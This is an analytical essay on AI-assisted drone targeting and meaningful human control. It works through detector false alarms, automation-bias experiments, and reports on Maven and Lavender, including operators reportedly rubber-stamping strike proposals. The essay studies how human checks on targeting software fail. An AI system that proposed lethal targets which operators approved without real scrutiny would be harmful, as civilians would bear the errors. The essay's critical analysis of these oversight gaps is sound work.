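A targeting detector could go wrong in the same way. Suppose the developers of the invented detector photographed army vehicles mostly on dirt tracks and civilian vehicles mostly on asphalt, and the program responds only to the surface. If 95% of the army vehicles in the test pictures are on dirt and 95% of the civilian ones are on asphalt, the program scores 95%. Then shelling closes the paved road, the bread vans take the track, and the detector boxes all of them. The program hasn't changed, and it would have boxed a bread van on the track before the shelling too.

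Features of people can also mislead a program. Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, imagines a program whose training data contains targets mostly from one ethnic group and civilians mostly from another. The program may then treat the first group's typical dress or appearance as a sign of being a target. In a region where the civilians also belong to the first group, it would propose many more of them as targets.

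Operators usually can't tell from a box which feature produced it. GZERO Media's *Inside the Pentagon's AI war machine* reports that American operators increasingly click "accept" without being able to see what the software is surfacing or why. They could still catch the error if they judged the vehicle by something else, such as its cargo. An operator who also assumes that anything on a dirt track near the front must be military will make the same mistakes as the detector, so the second check adds nothing.

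An average false alarm rate can mislead even when the detector responds to the vehicles themselves. Suppose the 800 civilian objects in the worked example are 750 cars, tractors and sheds and 50 trucks, and all 40 false alarms are trucks. The false alarm rate is 5% for civilian objects overall but 80% for civilian trucks. If an army truck had been civilian, it would most likely still have been a truck, so 80% is the relevant figure. With the careful operator, the drone strikes 8 of the 50 civilian trucks, or 16%, compared with 1% of all civilian objects. With the approver, it strikes 40 of the 50.

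Choosing the right civilian objects for comparison is partly a matter of judgement. A sensible approach is to keep the type of object, place, light and distance the same and vary only whether the object is civilian. This test gives much better evidence than a large set of mixed pictures, but it needs enough cases. A system that strikes one civilian truck in ten would still make no errors in a test of 20 civilian trucks about 12% of the time.

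### Facts the detector has no class for

Some facts can't change the detector's output because the developers gave it no class for them. Wolf's article explains why this happens so easily by distinguishing the features that legally make something a target from proxy features, which tend to go with them. Soldiers are lawful targets because they belong to the enemy's armed forces. Their uniform is a proxy, and a good one in a war where only soldiers wear uniforms and both armies require them to. Where fighters dress like everyone else, no single proxy is good enough, and a program has to combine many weak ones.

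Even a perfect proxy for membership does not distinguish soldiers whom the law protects. Wolf mentions medical personnel and combatants who are *hors de combat*, or out of the fight, for example because they are wounded or have surrendered. He writes in a footnote that accounting for them would require "negative features", which rule a target out. The invented detector has none, so if the crew of an army truck stops, climbs out and raises its hands, the software still draws a box correctly labelled "military vehicle".

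For surrender, the detector contributes nothing to tracking, and the system is only as responsive as its operator. The usual error counts don't show this. Suppose that 10 of the 180 right boxes in the worked example contain people who are surrendering, or wounded soldiers in an ambulance. If the careful operator doesn't notice and treats these like the other right boxes, 9 of the 10 strikes go ahead. Together with the 8 strikes on civilian objects, that makes 17 wrongful strikes out of 170, or 10% rather than 4.7%. Operator discrimination would still be 0.7, because the calculation counted those 10 boxes as right. To measure these errors, an examiner has to sort the boxes by whether an attack would be lawful, regardless of their labels.

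Developers can add classes, which would help with some facts. A large red cross on an ambulance roof is visible from the air. But surrender takes many forms, may last only seconds and may occupy a handful of pixels. A person's civilian role often isn't visible, since a farm worker and a fighter can sit in the same pickup.

A strike in Syria in 2019 may have depended on such a fact. American special forces were raiding the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the village of Barisha. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, reports that Maven's software detected a nearby vehicle that human observers had missed, and that the ground commander called in an attack. Helicopters hit the vehicle, killing two men and tearing off the right arm of a third, Barakat. He told the American broadcaster NPR that the three were farm labourers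 on their way home from an olive press.

The US military rejected Barakat's claim and never released the results of a second review. If his account is right, the detector still correctly marked a vehicle. A person had to judge from other evidence whether the men inside were fighters. A commander ordered the strike and helicopter crews carried it out, so it wasn't entirely a click-to-confirm strike. But a drone operator shown a box around a vehicle would have to make the same judgment with fewer people to consult.

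Wolf describes two ways for an operator to catch a wrong proposal. One is a plausibility check, in which the operator judges whether the proposal seems right by looking at it and perhaps some of the underlying data. The other is to check a feature that the software hasn't used. His example is Lavender, an Israeli program that, according to the magazine +972, rated residents of Gaza from 1 to 100 by how likely they were to be militants. The magazine reported that operators checked only that the person was male. The report's accuracy is disputed, and Wolf uses it only as an illustration.

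A new feature helps only if it separates right proposals from wrong ones. Suppose a program proposes 100 people, of whom 80 are fighters, all men, and 20 are civilians, 5 of them women. Checking for sex removes the 5 women and leaves 15 civilians among 95 targets. The operator approves every fighter and 75% of the civilians, so the operator's discrimination is 1 − 0.75 = 0.25, and it is zero between fighters and civilian men. Checking whether the person has laid down their arms, or what is in the truck, would address facts that bear directly on whether the attack is lawful.

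### How accurate are detectors in use?

The best-known recent figures are the Pentagon's for Maven, about 60% accuracy compared with 84% for human analysts. Military Times repeated them in March 2026 from the 2024 Bloomberg report, without giving the sensor, the classes of object or the number of test images. The figures are at least two years old, and they may hide large differences in accuracy between types of imagery, since Maven's algorithms have analysed drone video, photographs, security camera feeds and satellite images.

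"Accuracy" is also ambiguous. The invented detector could be called 94% accurate because it sorts 940 of 1,000 objects correctly, counting the 760 civilian objects it leaves unboxed. By that measure, a program that never boxed anything would be 80% accurate. The detector also finds 90% of the military objects, and 82% of its boxes are right. If Maven's 60% is the share of boxes that are right, an approver would strike 40 wrong objects in every 100. If it is the share of military objects that the software finds, it doesn't measure how often the software boxes civilian objects.

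The 84% figure for human analysts also doesn't measure how well an operator checks a machine's proposals, because the analysts identified objects unaided. Even if both figures are sound, they don't show whether the people and the software fail on the same objects.

The detector and the operator may often fail in the same conditions. Airwars lists snow, dense foliage and decoys among the things that hinder Maven, and notes that its accuracy can drop in deserts such as western Iraq, where weather can change the landscape abruptly. Fog and foliage also hide a vehicle from an operator watching the same video, so the detector is least accurate when the operator is least able to correct it. A good decoy may deceive both even in clear weather.

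Older evidence suggests the same. According to Kraus, American special operators in Somalia, where Maven's algorithms were first used in late 2017, found the software useless and disconnected it. Later it sometimes helped, and during one raid an algorithm detected a person hiding in bushes whom all the human observers had missed. Even so, more than half of its detections were wrong, so an operator who confirmed every one would have been wrong more often than right.

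By 2024 the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, one of Maven's main users, was testing the system every 90 days. People stood over the analysts as the software labeled an object a tank and the analyst said whether it was one. The corps then compared the results with a baseline from 2020. In a conference talk covered in *18th Airborne Corps' 'Tricky' AI Journey*, a report by the military communications association AFCEA, the corps' deputy commander, Brigadier General John Cogbill, gave Maven a "C" and said the results improved every time.

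Regular retesting is valuable, but this procedure, as he described it, has weaknesses. The analyst hears the label before judging, which may influence the answer. Checking labels also reveals false alarms better than missed targets. And agreement between analyst and software doesn't show that both are right unless someone knows independently what the object was.

Public evidence is even thinner for the small drones used in Ukraine. Ihor Matviyuk of Aero Center estimates that automatic targeting captures less than half of the targets, but that estimate doesn't cover how many civilian objects the software marks as targets. He told Military Times that automatic targeting works in large offensives, where targets aren't camouflaged. That claim is about finding enemy vehicles, and civilians may be on the same open roads.

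Software does not necessarily track facts worse than people do. Wolf sees no intrinsic reason why a method that uses AI should produce more false alarms. Some members of the Maven team go much further. During the 2021 withdrawal, an American drone strike in Kabul that did not use Maven killed ten civilians. One team member claimed that they would have lived had the military adopted the software sooner. That might be true, but he offered no test of how the software would have classified the scene. Modern War Institute (2026), a research centre at the US military academy, claims more cautiously that algorithms can identify objects at a greater scale than people can, but not necessarily more accurately.

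Figures on civilian deaths can't settle the matter either. Shabibi examined American operations in Somalia and found no evidence that introducing Maven reduced harm to civilians, which increased. But the number of strikes that Maven aided is classified, and the increase could also have come from more strikes or looser rules. The finding weakens confident claims that the software saves lives, but it doesn't show that the detector caused the additional deaths.

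### Repairs and their price

Article 57 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions already obliges those who plan or decide on an attack to "do everything feasible" to verify that the target is military. Wolf argues that this duty covers every stage, from the choice of features to the operator's final check. On his reading, "feasible" allows an armed force to weigh the civilian lives a precaution would save against the military disadvantage it would cause. Measuring the false alarm rate is therefore a sensible start. Halving a rate of two in ten spares far more people than halving a rate of one in a hundred, so it may justify delays that the smaller gain would not.

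One fix is independent imagery, such as a second drone that views each box from another angle with a thermal camera. The crew strikes only if this view also looks military. If 90% of the right boxes and 20% of the wrong ones pass, the crew hits 8 civilian objects in 170 strikes, the same as the careful operator. This assumes that the second camera is equally likely to catch every error. If half of the 40 wrong boxes are old army trucks that civilians now drive, both cameras will show a military truck. Those 20 pass, along with 4 of the others, so 24 of 186 strikes (12.9%) hit civilian objects.

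The sources should not be prone to the same errors. An enlarged view of the same frame can make details easier to see, but it can't show what is behind the truck, and a second detector trained on the same pictures will probably repeat the first one's mistakes. Some of the best evidence may come from sources other than cameras, such as a phone call to someone in the village. The evidence also has to be current, unlike the outdated intelligence that reportedly led American forces to hit a school in Minab, Iran, in February 2026.

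Giving reviewers more time to check each target is another repair, but it conflicts with the reason for using the software. GZERO Media (2026) reports that Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before the military added language models to it and 5,000 afterwards, and that Manson sees the ability to cross-check quietly eroding. If 20 people each spent 12 hours a day checking proposals, they would have a little over 14 minutes for each at 1,000 a day and less than three at 5,000. An armed force can restore the time by checking fewer targets or adding staff, and Wolf counts both as military drawbacks.

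Extra time helps only if it brings new information. The hypothetical crew has ten seconds before a vehicle leaves the frame. Giving them a minute with one frozen, grainy image would help little, but a minute of live video may show passengers getting out, children approaching or soldiers raising their hands. Watching longer may be the only way to notice facts that the detector has no class for.

Armed forces can also restrict the weapon to places without civilians, as the commander does by closing the road. This matters more when civilian objects far outnumber military ones. In a town with 20 military and 980 civilian objects, the detector from the worked example would box 18 military objects and 49 civilian ones, so 73% of its boxes would be wrong. Tests on a firing range full of tanks would not reveal this error rate.

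Closing the road doesn't change the detector, which would box a bread van that got through as readily as before. But the system also includes the commander, who would have seen any civilian traffic before takeoff and kept the drone on the ground. The factual half of the condition therefore depends on how good the roadblock is and whether the commander would hear that it had failed. Closing the road doesn't help a soldier who climbs out of a truck with raised hands. The drone will still hit the truck unless someone is watching and calls off the strike.

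## How well people catch the machine's errors when asked to confirm

The hypothetical careful operator rejects 80% of the wrong boxes. Many experiments can't show whether real people come close, because they record only how often people follow a machine's advice. The more useful ones give participants both right and wrong advice and count how often they follow each.

Such experiments mostly test for automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice despite available evidence against it. Armed forces met the problem long before current AI. In 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, blame the accidents partly on faulty automatic identification and partly on an established practice of relying on the automated settings. Mary Cummings,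 an engineer who had worked on software for redirecting cruise missiles in flight, warned in 2004 that people tend not to look for contrary evidence once a computer has offered a solution. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, compare Army and Navy air-defence incidents with others involving Tesla's Autopilot and Boeing and Airbus aircraft. They conclude that the bias can lead even knowledgeable users to make obvious errors.

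### Reversing a decision to strike

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, tested 135 students in a laboratory and 423 Americans online. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight aerial pictures of buildings for about two-thirds of a second each, every one marked with an enemy or civilian symbol. They then saw one picture again without its symbol and had to say which symbol it had carried. A robot gave its opinion, and participants answered again and chose whether to fire a missile. The robot disagreed with the first answer half the time, whether or not that answer was correct.

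When the robot disagreed, the students reversed their answer in 58.3% of cases and the online participants in 67.3%. The students' accuracy fell from 72.1% on their first answers to 53.8% after a disagreement, and the online participants' accuracy fell from 65.0% to 41.3%.

The reversal rates measure agreement with the robot. Discrimination, meaning how well people told the robot's correct answers from its wrong ones, has to be worked out from the accuracy figures, which is possible because the robot was right about half the time. The estimates below assume that first answers were equally accurate whether or not the robot then disagreed.

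| Participants | Answer matched right advice | Answer matched wrong advice | Operator discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students, first answer | 72.1% | 27.9% | 0.44 |
| Students, after the robot's opinion | 91.2% | 65.8% | 0.25 |
| Online, first answer | 65.0% | 35.0% | 0.30 |
| Online, after the robot's opinion | 85.4% | 79.7% | 0.06 |

Listening to the robot lowered the students' discrimination scores by over two-fifths and the online group's by about four-fifths. Someone who ignored it would have kept the higher score. By the end, the online participants were close to approving the robot's judgments without scrutiny.

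Unlike a drone operator with live video, who can zoom in or circle back, the participants relied on a fading memory and couldn't look again. The online participants also rated the robot as better at the task than themselves, and they had little chance to discover that its opinions were worthless because nobody told them how earlier rounds had turned out. Real crews don't always learn the outcome either. It is mildly reassuring that participants were less willing to reverse an answer of "civilian" than an answer of "enemy", because the dangerous error in a click-to-confirm strike is to accept "enemy" when the target is a civilian.

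### Friendly or enemy aircraft

Horowitz and Kahn ran a larger experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Respondents learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by features such as the shape of the wings and tail. They did five practice rounds and then ten timed ones, with either 7 or 10 seconds for each aircraft. After most answers, they received a recommendation from either an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The recommendation was right or wrong at random.

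Respondents changed their answer 23% of the time. After AI advice, the estimated probability of a change was 20% for people who knew least about AI, 25% for people with moderate knowledge and 16% for those who knew most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI and that more knowledge corrects this.

That may be so, but their main measure counts every change of answer alike, whether it corrected a mistake or replaced a correct answer with a wrong one. An appendix comes closer to measuring whether people could tell good advice from bad. Among respondents who had done badly in practice, those who knew little about AI improved their answers in only about half of the changes they made on an algorithm's advice, roughly what blind switching would produce. For those who knew most, the figure was nearly 70%. Respondents on average got 2.65 of the five practice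 rounds right, hardly better than guessing, so many of them had little judgement of their own to set against the advice.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's military academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were no older than 25 and had been to university. The cadets got 77% of the practice rounds right, against 52% for the civilians. In the easier timed rounds, where a careful look at the picture was enough to settle the answer, wrong AI advice changed civilians' answers in about 18% of cases and cadets' answers in about 8%. The difference remained after adjusting for practice scores. The cadets' training may explain it, though they also took the test three years later than the civilians, and fewer than half of those invited took part.

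This is the best evidence so far that future officers can resist bad advice under time pressure. But the 8% includes only the wrong recommendations that changed a cadet's mind, so it understates how often cadets ended up agreeing with wrong advice. A cadet who misidentified the aircraft and kept that answer after the AI made the same mistake counted as having correctly rejected the advice. If the cadets' first answers were as accurate as in practice, 23% of the wrong recommendations matched a mistake they had already made. Adding the 8% gives about 31%. An operator who confirmed 31% of wrong boxes would not be disastrous, but would do much worse than the invented careful operator, who confirms 20%.

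The same problem affects the opposite finding. Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4% of trials and civilians in 45.1%, and they treat this as a sign of widespread "algorithm aversion", meaning too little trust in a machine. Their total of 516 cadet trials is close to the roughly 524 easier rounds in which cadets received any AI advice (236 cadets × five rounds × four of the nine conditions). It therefore seems to include rounds in which the advice repeated the cadet's own correct answer. Keeping a correct answer after the AI agrees with it isn't aversion, so the true rate of over-rejection is probably much lower.

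Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the experimenters described the adviser as extensively tested (8.5%) as when they described it as still in testing (4.6%). Kahn and colleagues consider this good calibration, and it would be sensible outside the laboratory. But both advisers were equally accurate in the experiment, so the cadets were responding to the description. An operator whose commander describes a detector as thoroughly tested might likewise trust it more, even if the tests took place in another season or on another front.

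### Red and blue markers

In the experiments above, people answered before they saw the machine's answer, but an operator in a click-to-confirm strike sees the machine's box first. The experiment in *Human-AI Teaming Under Deception* (Baker, Hinton and colleagues, 2025) came closest to this arrangement. Seventeen volunteers wore virtual-reality headsets that showed the ground from a simulated drone. As each object came into view, a marker appeared over it, red if the AI classed it as a target and blue if not. The volunteers had 2.5 seconds to press either a "target" or a "non-target" button. The experimenters had warned them that the AI wasn't perfect.

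In dim light the average volunteer was right 84.5% of the time overall, but only 43.5% of the time when the marker was wrong, which is worse than guessing at random. The published averages imply that about one marker in six was wrong and that volunteers agreed with around 92% of the right ones. They agreed with 56.5% of the wrong ones, so their discrimination (the difference between the two rates) was about 0.35.

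A score of 0.35 means that the volunteers added information, but they were no more accurate than the AI alone. Of every 100 markers the AI placed, about 84 were right and 16 wrong. The volunteers corrected about 7 of the 16 and overruled about 7 of the 84, so they still had about 84 right. For a weapon, this trade-off may still be worthwhile, because letting a military vehicle go is usually a smaller harm than striking a civilian one. However, the figures combine red and blue markers, so they don't show how often people confirmed a red marker over a harmless object.

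Some volunteers did better than the machine, and the best member of each simulated group of eight averaged 91%. Voting didn't bring the others up to that level. Baker and colleagues took a majority vote of eight people's separate answers, which was right 99% of the time when the marker was right and 42.6% of the time when it was wrong. Majority votes work when people make different mistakes, but here one wrong marker misled most of them together. A drone unit that adds a second approver who looks at the same box on the same screen should therefore expect less protection than two independent checks would give. Asking people how sure they were wouldn't have fixed the vote either, since even the most confident answers were right only about 58% of the time under a wrong marker.

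The experiment had no condition without markers, so we can't tell how much the marker worsened performance and how much the dim light did. The volunteers also weren't flying the drone and couldn't slow it down for another look.

### Experts, and people who trust too little

People sometimes reject a machine's correct output. In 1988 the crew of the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people aboard. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, mistakenly overrode it. A click-to-confirm operator can't make quite this mistake, because the drone doesn't strike an object that has no box. The crew of an ordinary drone can, so comparisons between the two should count such errors.

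Most of the volunteers in these experiments were also amateurs at the task. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) lists nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. All four tested experts on tasks from their own work. The evidence was much weaker in the studies that did find the bias among experts doing realistic tasks. Five of the nine recruited online workers, who earn more by finishing quickly and had no stake in the answers. So the results for students and online volunteers probably overstate the bias in an experienced drone pilot who has a clear picture and enough time. But the experts' advantage seems to depend on caring about the answer and being able to check it, and a unit can lose both.

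People also seem more guarded when a machine offers moral advice. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of military decision-making, no participant with a robot adviser reported following it blindly, and one wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." These are participants' own accounts of their reasons, so they don't show how often anyone followed bad advice or rejected good advice. A target box also doesn't look like moral advice, though an operator who accepts it may be deciding that someone should die.

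### Twenty seconds per name

The best-known allegation of rubber-stamping in war concerns Lavender, the program Israel reportedly used to pick out militants in Gaza. *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* (Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini, 2026) retells the allegation, which anonymous sources within the Israeli military made to +972 and its Hebrew partner Local Call. One source said that staff often served only as a "rubber stamp" for the machine's decisions. The source reported normally spending about 20 seconds on each name before authorising a bombing, just to make sure that the marked person was male. Lavender reportedly made errors in about 10% of cases, sometimes marking people with only a loose connection to militant groups or none.

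The accounts of pressure to produce many targets come from an earlier report by the same outlets, mainly about Habsora, a system that proposes buildings and other structures to bomb. Sources said automation had raised output from 50 targets a year to 100 a day. One compared the work to a factory, said there was no time to look deeply into a target, and complained that superiors judged staff by how many targets they produced.

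In April 2024, the Israeli military denied the account of Lavender. It said that it doesn't use an AI system to identify militants or predict who is one, that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts must independently verify each target. Citing a later Washington Post investigation, Kahn and colleagues think the early reports that officers had only seconds to decide were probably wrong, and that the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence commanders had chosen to accept.

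No one outside the Israeli military can tell from this how well the officers distinguished right names from wrong ones. The 10% error rate applies to the program's list before anyone checked it, and neither side has published how many right and wrong names the officers rejected. But if the officers checked only each person's sex, and nearly all the people wrongly marked were men, about 10% of the approved names would still have been wrong.

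The 20 seconds attracted most of the attention, but the time may matter less than what the officers looked at. The West Point cadets had at most 10 seconds and usually resisted bad advice, because they could tell the answer from the wings and tail in the picture. Membership in an armed group isn't visible in that way, and spending longer confirming a man's sex wouldn't have helped the officers detect it.

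Amoroso and colleagues separate time pressure that the situation imposes from time pressure that superiors create. A government that detects a nuclear launch has less than 30 minutes to respond because of how fast missiles fly. The invented drone crew has ten seconds because the vehicle is about to leave the frame. If the reports from Israel are accurate, superiors created much of the haste there and could have ended it by asking for fewer targets. Amoroso and colleagues add that officers have a personal reason to approve, because they can blame the machine if they let a bad proposal through but take the blame themselves if they wrongly overrule it. They conclude that Israel's use of these systems violated the duty to take precautions in attack, though this conclusion depends on the reliability of anonymous testimony.

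### Testing the operators

An armed force doesn't have to rely on leaks or on experiments with students, because it can plant boxes with known contents in its own training. The examiner would mix several kinds:

- military vehicles that the detector has labelled correctly, for comparison;
- civilian vehicles that it has labelled military;
- old army trucks that civilians now drive;
- vehicles with an accurate label that nobody may attack, such as an army ambulance or a truck whose crew is surrendering.

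The software would log each confirmation and rejection with the type of box, the time the operator took, the light and the distance. The results must stay separate by type. An operator who rejects nine bread vans out of ten but confirms every ambulance has a specific gap in attention or training that an average would hide.

Examiners can also record what operators think before any box appears. *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (2026), a study of operators who receive AI warnings about intrusions into drone systems, logs each decision before and after the advice. It measures how often people who were wrong accept correct advice and how often people who were right reject incorrect advice. A similar log would have distinguished the cadets' existing mistakes from rejections, which looked the same in their results. A drone unit could collect these logs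 on some flights by delaying the box for a few seconds.

The test should also cover busy periods. *Task load dependent decision referrals for joint binary classification in human-automation teams* (2025) estimates the two rates needed to measure operator discrimination at four workloads, from 6 to 15 tasks. Its experimenters discarded the data of anyone who completed less than 55% of the tasks, which left 18 of the 28 participants. That is defensible in a laboratory, but a unit that did the same would exclude the operators who had fallen behind, who may be the most likely to click without looking.

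Small samples also make an operator's error rate hard to estimate. If an operator confirms 8 of 40 planted wrong boxes, the best estimate is 20%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 36%. If the 40 boxes are split evenly among four types, the estimate for each type rests on only ten boxes. Pooling results across a unit gives more precise figures but can hide an operator who confirms everything.

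Planting more wrong boxes would improve the statistics but make the test less realistic, because people who expect errors look for them. George, Suryana and colleagues (2026) had a similar problem in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, which tested 24 drivers in a simulator. In every automated trial, the car silently steered towards a motorcycle unless the driver intervened. The motorcycle's position varied so that drivers couldn't learn where to expect it, but they had been told that the automation might fail, and after a few trials they could guess that it would. Someone whose detector has been right for three weeks has less reason to expect errors. A 2016 review that Kahn and colleagues cite found that people commit more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varies. If a detector's boxes are wrong one time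 in a hundred, a realistic test with 40 wrong boxes needs 4,000 proposals, which would take the invented crew more than 130 afternoons at 30 boxes an afternoon.

Planted boxes can't show whether operators would catch errors that the examiner didn't think of, such as a new kind of decoy. They also don't show whether operators notice military vehicles that the detector fails to box, which requires a separate check. An operator in a simulator also isn't afraid, hasn't just lost a friend and knows that no one will die.

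A training session usually has no quota either, so it would miss the pressure the Israeli sources described. Logs from real operations could help, even though nobody knows which of the rejected boxes were wrong. If operators approve a larger share of boxes and spend less time on each in the week after headquarters asks for more targets, while the detector and the terrain stay the same, they are probably checking less.

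## Tracking human reasons through a yes-or-no click

An operator who spots every wrong box may still have reasons that the weapon offers no way to act on. The operator can approve a strike or not approve it, but people deciding whether to attack usually have more to weigh than that. One can build an argument from this that click-to-confirm strikes fail the tracking condition:

1. To meet the condition, a strike must vary with the relevant human reasons.
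2. The operator can change the outcome only by withholding approval.
3. Reasons to wait, warn people, choose another weapon or strike something without a box can't pass through the click.
4. Reasons that arise after lock-on can't pass through it either, unless someone can call off the strike.

If this is right, better operators wouldn't solve the problem, because the careful operator and the approver have the same two options.

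### What a refusal can do

The opening premise is too strong as stated. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require sufficient responsiveness to the relevant reasons, so a strike has to vary with the reasons that matter most, not with all of them. In an attack, many of those are reasons not to go ahead. The vehicle may be a bread van, its crew may be surrendering, or a child may be standing beside it. Refusing is the right response in each case. As long as the question is whether to strike this object now with this drone, a yes or no is enough.

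The claim that the operator can only withhold approval is true of the button, but the crew usually has other options. The crew in the invented example can circle back, zoom in or radio the commander, and the 2018 account applies to the whole system, including these options. They are of little use, however, if a vehicle will leave the frame in ten seconds. If reaching the commander takes a minute, the only alternative to approval is refusal. The claim can therefore be true or false of the same drone, depending on how much time the crew has.

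However much time operators have, they can take objects off the detector's list but can't add any. In the worked example with 1,000 objects, the detector fails to box 20 of the 200 military ones, so the operator can't approve strikes on those 20. That is usually a military loss and not a moral problem. But if one of the 20 is a rocket launcher firing on a village, people's lives depend on hitting it, and an operator who can see it still can't approve a strike because there is no box to confirm.

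| Operator's reason | What refusing achieves | What it can't achieve |
|---|---|---|
| The vehicle is civilian | This drone spares it | Stopping another crew from striking it |
| The passengers will get out in a minute | Nobody dies now | A strike on the empty vehicle, if it drives off first |
| People nearby need a warning | Nobody dies now | The warning |
| A smaller charge would spare the house next door | The house survives | The strike with the smaller charge |
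| A launcher without a box is firing on a village | Nothing | Stopping the launcher |

In the middle three rows, refusing the strike spares people but loses the target. A commander who loses many targets this way may start pressing operators to approve. Some of these limits apply only to particular screens. Maven's users can compare weapons before they order a strike, so they can act on a reason to choose a different one. An ordinary drone crew that can still mark an object by hand could target the launcher.

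The first row may matter most, because the operator has done everything right. Suppose an operator refuses a box around an army truck because its crew has climbed out with raised hands. The software records the same rejection it would record for a blurred picture or a false alarm. Two minutes later a second drone approaches from the other side, where the truck hides the men. Its detector correctly boxes the truck, and its operator confirms. The strike goes ahead even though someone in the system recognised a decisive reason against it. The system resembles Fischer and Ravizza's agoraphobic, who sees that they ought to go out and help but can't.

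So a click can't convey most of the reasons on the list, but this often does no moral harm. It does harm when people's safety depends on acting rather than refraining, and when someone other than the person who refused needs to know why.

### Twelve seconds without a link

Refusing to confirm a strike helps only before lock-on. Suppose the invented drone locks on to a truck from 500 metres and flies at 25 metres a second, so it reaches the truck in 20 seconds. If jamming cuts the link 300 metres from the truck, the crew can order the drone to break off during the first 8 seconds, but nobody can intervene during the last 12. A person walking at 1.4 metres a second covers about 17 metres in those 12 seconds.

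The crew can't use all of the 8 seconds either. If the video arrives 2 seconds late and the operator needs another 1.5 to react, the crew can break off the strike only in response to something that happens within 4.5 seconds of the click. Anything that happens in the remaining 15.5 seconds of the flight comes too late to affect the strike. If people were equally likely to walk up to the truck at any moment of the flight, the crew could respond in time in fewer than a quarter of cases.

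How much harm this does depends on the surroundings. Suppose the charge is dangerous within 10 metres. Anyone within about 27 metres of the truck when the link fails could be inside the danger zone at impact, so the crew has to know who is in an area about seven times the size of that zone. On a road in normal use, a car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour covers 167 metres in those 12 seconds, and a camera zoomed in on the truck probably won't show it coming.

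A longer lock-on range can make this better or worse. Newer Underdog modules can lock on from 2,000 metres, which would mean an 80-second flight at the same speed. If the crew can break off the attack until the link fails, they have 68 seconds to correct a mistake, and the last 12 remain beyond their control, as before. If the drone accepts no orders after lock-on, people near the target have 80 seconds to move, enough to walk 112 metres, and the crew can't call off the strike in response.

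Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2019) argue in *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness* that delay alone doesn't break the connection between reasons and behaviour. They imagine a vehicle on Mars that faithfully follows the steering of someone on Earth, about 14 minutes late. The driver's intention to avoid a crater is still the reason closest to what the vehicle does. That seems right, but a crater doesn't move during the delay as a pedestrian would. For a strike, delay matters when the relevant facts can change before an order arrives. The premise about lock-on is therefore much stronger for a village street than for a truck parked in an empty field, where there may be nothing left to learn.

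### Reasons from further up the chain

The argument so far has assumed that the operator's reasons are the ones that count. Defenders of the click can answer that the 2018 account also allows the relevant reasons to be those of a commander or a legislator. *Human-controllable AI*, a 2025 review, likewise notes that tracking need not take the form of direct human action. If the law permits attacks on military vehicles, and the commander has ordered attacks on such vehicles on this road this afternoon, a strike on an army truck there follows the reasons of both the legislator and the commander, even if the operator adds none.

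Mecacci and Santoni de Sio developed a scale for sorting these reasons in their work on partly self-driving cars. They drew on the philosophy of action, where writers such as Elizabeth Anscombe and Michael Bratman had studied how a single act can serve several intentions, some closer to the act than others. A driver might turn right to leave the motorway, leave the motorway to go home, and go home to be rested for work. The intention to turn is proximal, and the plan to be rested is more distal. Norms and laws, which belong to a society and not to any one driver, are more distal still. Proximal reasons tend to be simpler and closer in time to the behaviour. The scale only orders reasons, so it has no fixed point at which proximal reasons end and distal ones begin.

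For the hypothetical crew, the operator's intention to hit this truck is the most proximal reason. The commander's plan to keep ammunition from reaching the front tonight is more distant, and the law of war is more distant still. A single strike can track all three.

Some writers take this as a reason to do without the click. An opinion piece in Breaking Defense (2026) argues against halting an automated process at a crucial point to ask for human input, because this slows the software and leaves the person only a narrow set of options. It proposes building the commander's intent into the system beforehand. *Synthesized Command & Control*, an article with a similar proposal, prefers continuously applied rules to occasional human intervention. Both accept that a late yes or no conveys little, and conclude that the commander should decide more in advance. But the limits of the click suggest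 letting the operator say more than yes or no.

On Mecacci and Santoni de Sio's own account, distal reasons affect behaviour only through more proximal ones. A commander's order affects the invented drone's strikes through the choice of area, hours, threshold, classes and crew. A ban on striking civilian cars can be built into the settings, to the extent that the detector can recognise civilian cars. The rule against attacking soldiers who surrender can't be, because the detector has no class for surrender. Although this rule is a very distal reason, whether it applies depends on what a few men did in the last ten seconds. Someone who sees them has to apply it, and in a click-to-confirm strike that person is the operator. Tracking a commander's or lawmaker's reasons of this kind therefore still depends on the operator's click.

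The law and policy site Just Security treats the decisions of developers, commanders and operators of AI-enabled weapons as a continuum, and warns that people may wrongly assume human control exists somewhere along it. The commander may assume the operator is watching for surrender, while the operator assumes the commander would not have approved the road if surrender were likely.

### Every click right, and the plan fails

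A system can also track proximal reasons almost perfectly and still fail to track distal ones. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio show this with the fatal 2016 crash of a Tesla on Autopilot, which hit a lorry. In one sense the driver had control throughout, since the car would have slowed if he had braked in time. But he also wanted to arrive alive, and the car couldn't act on that. Its sensors didn't recognise the lorry, and it didn't detect that he was in no position to take over, so it never slowed down and stopped at the roadside.

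A click-to-confirm weapon that strikes if and only if the operator clicks is like the car's brakes, because it exactly follows the operator's intention about this box. The commander cannot tell from this whether the strikes serve the plan.

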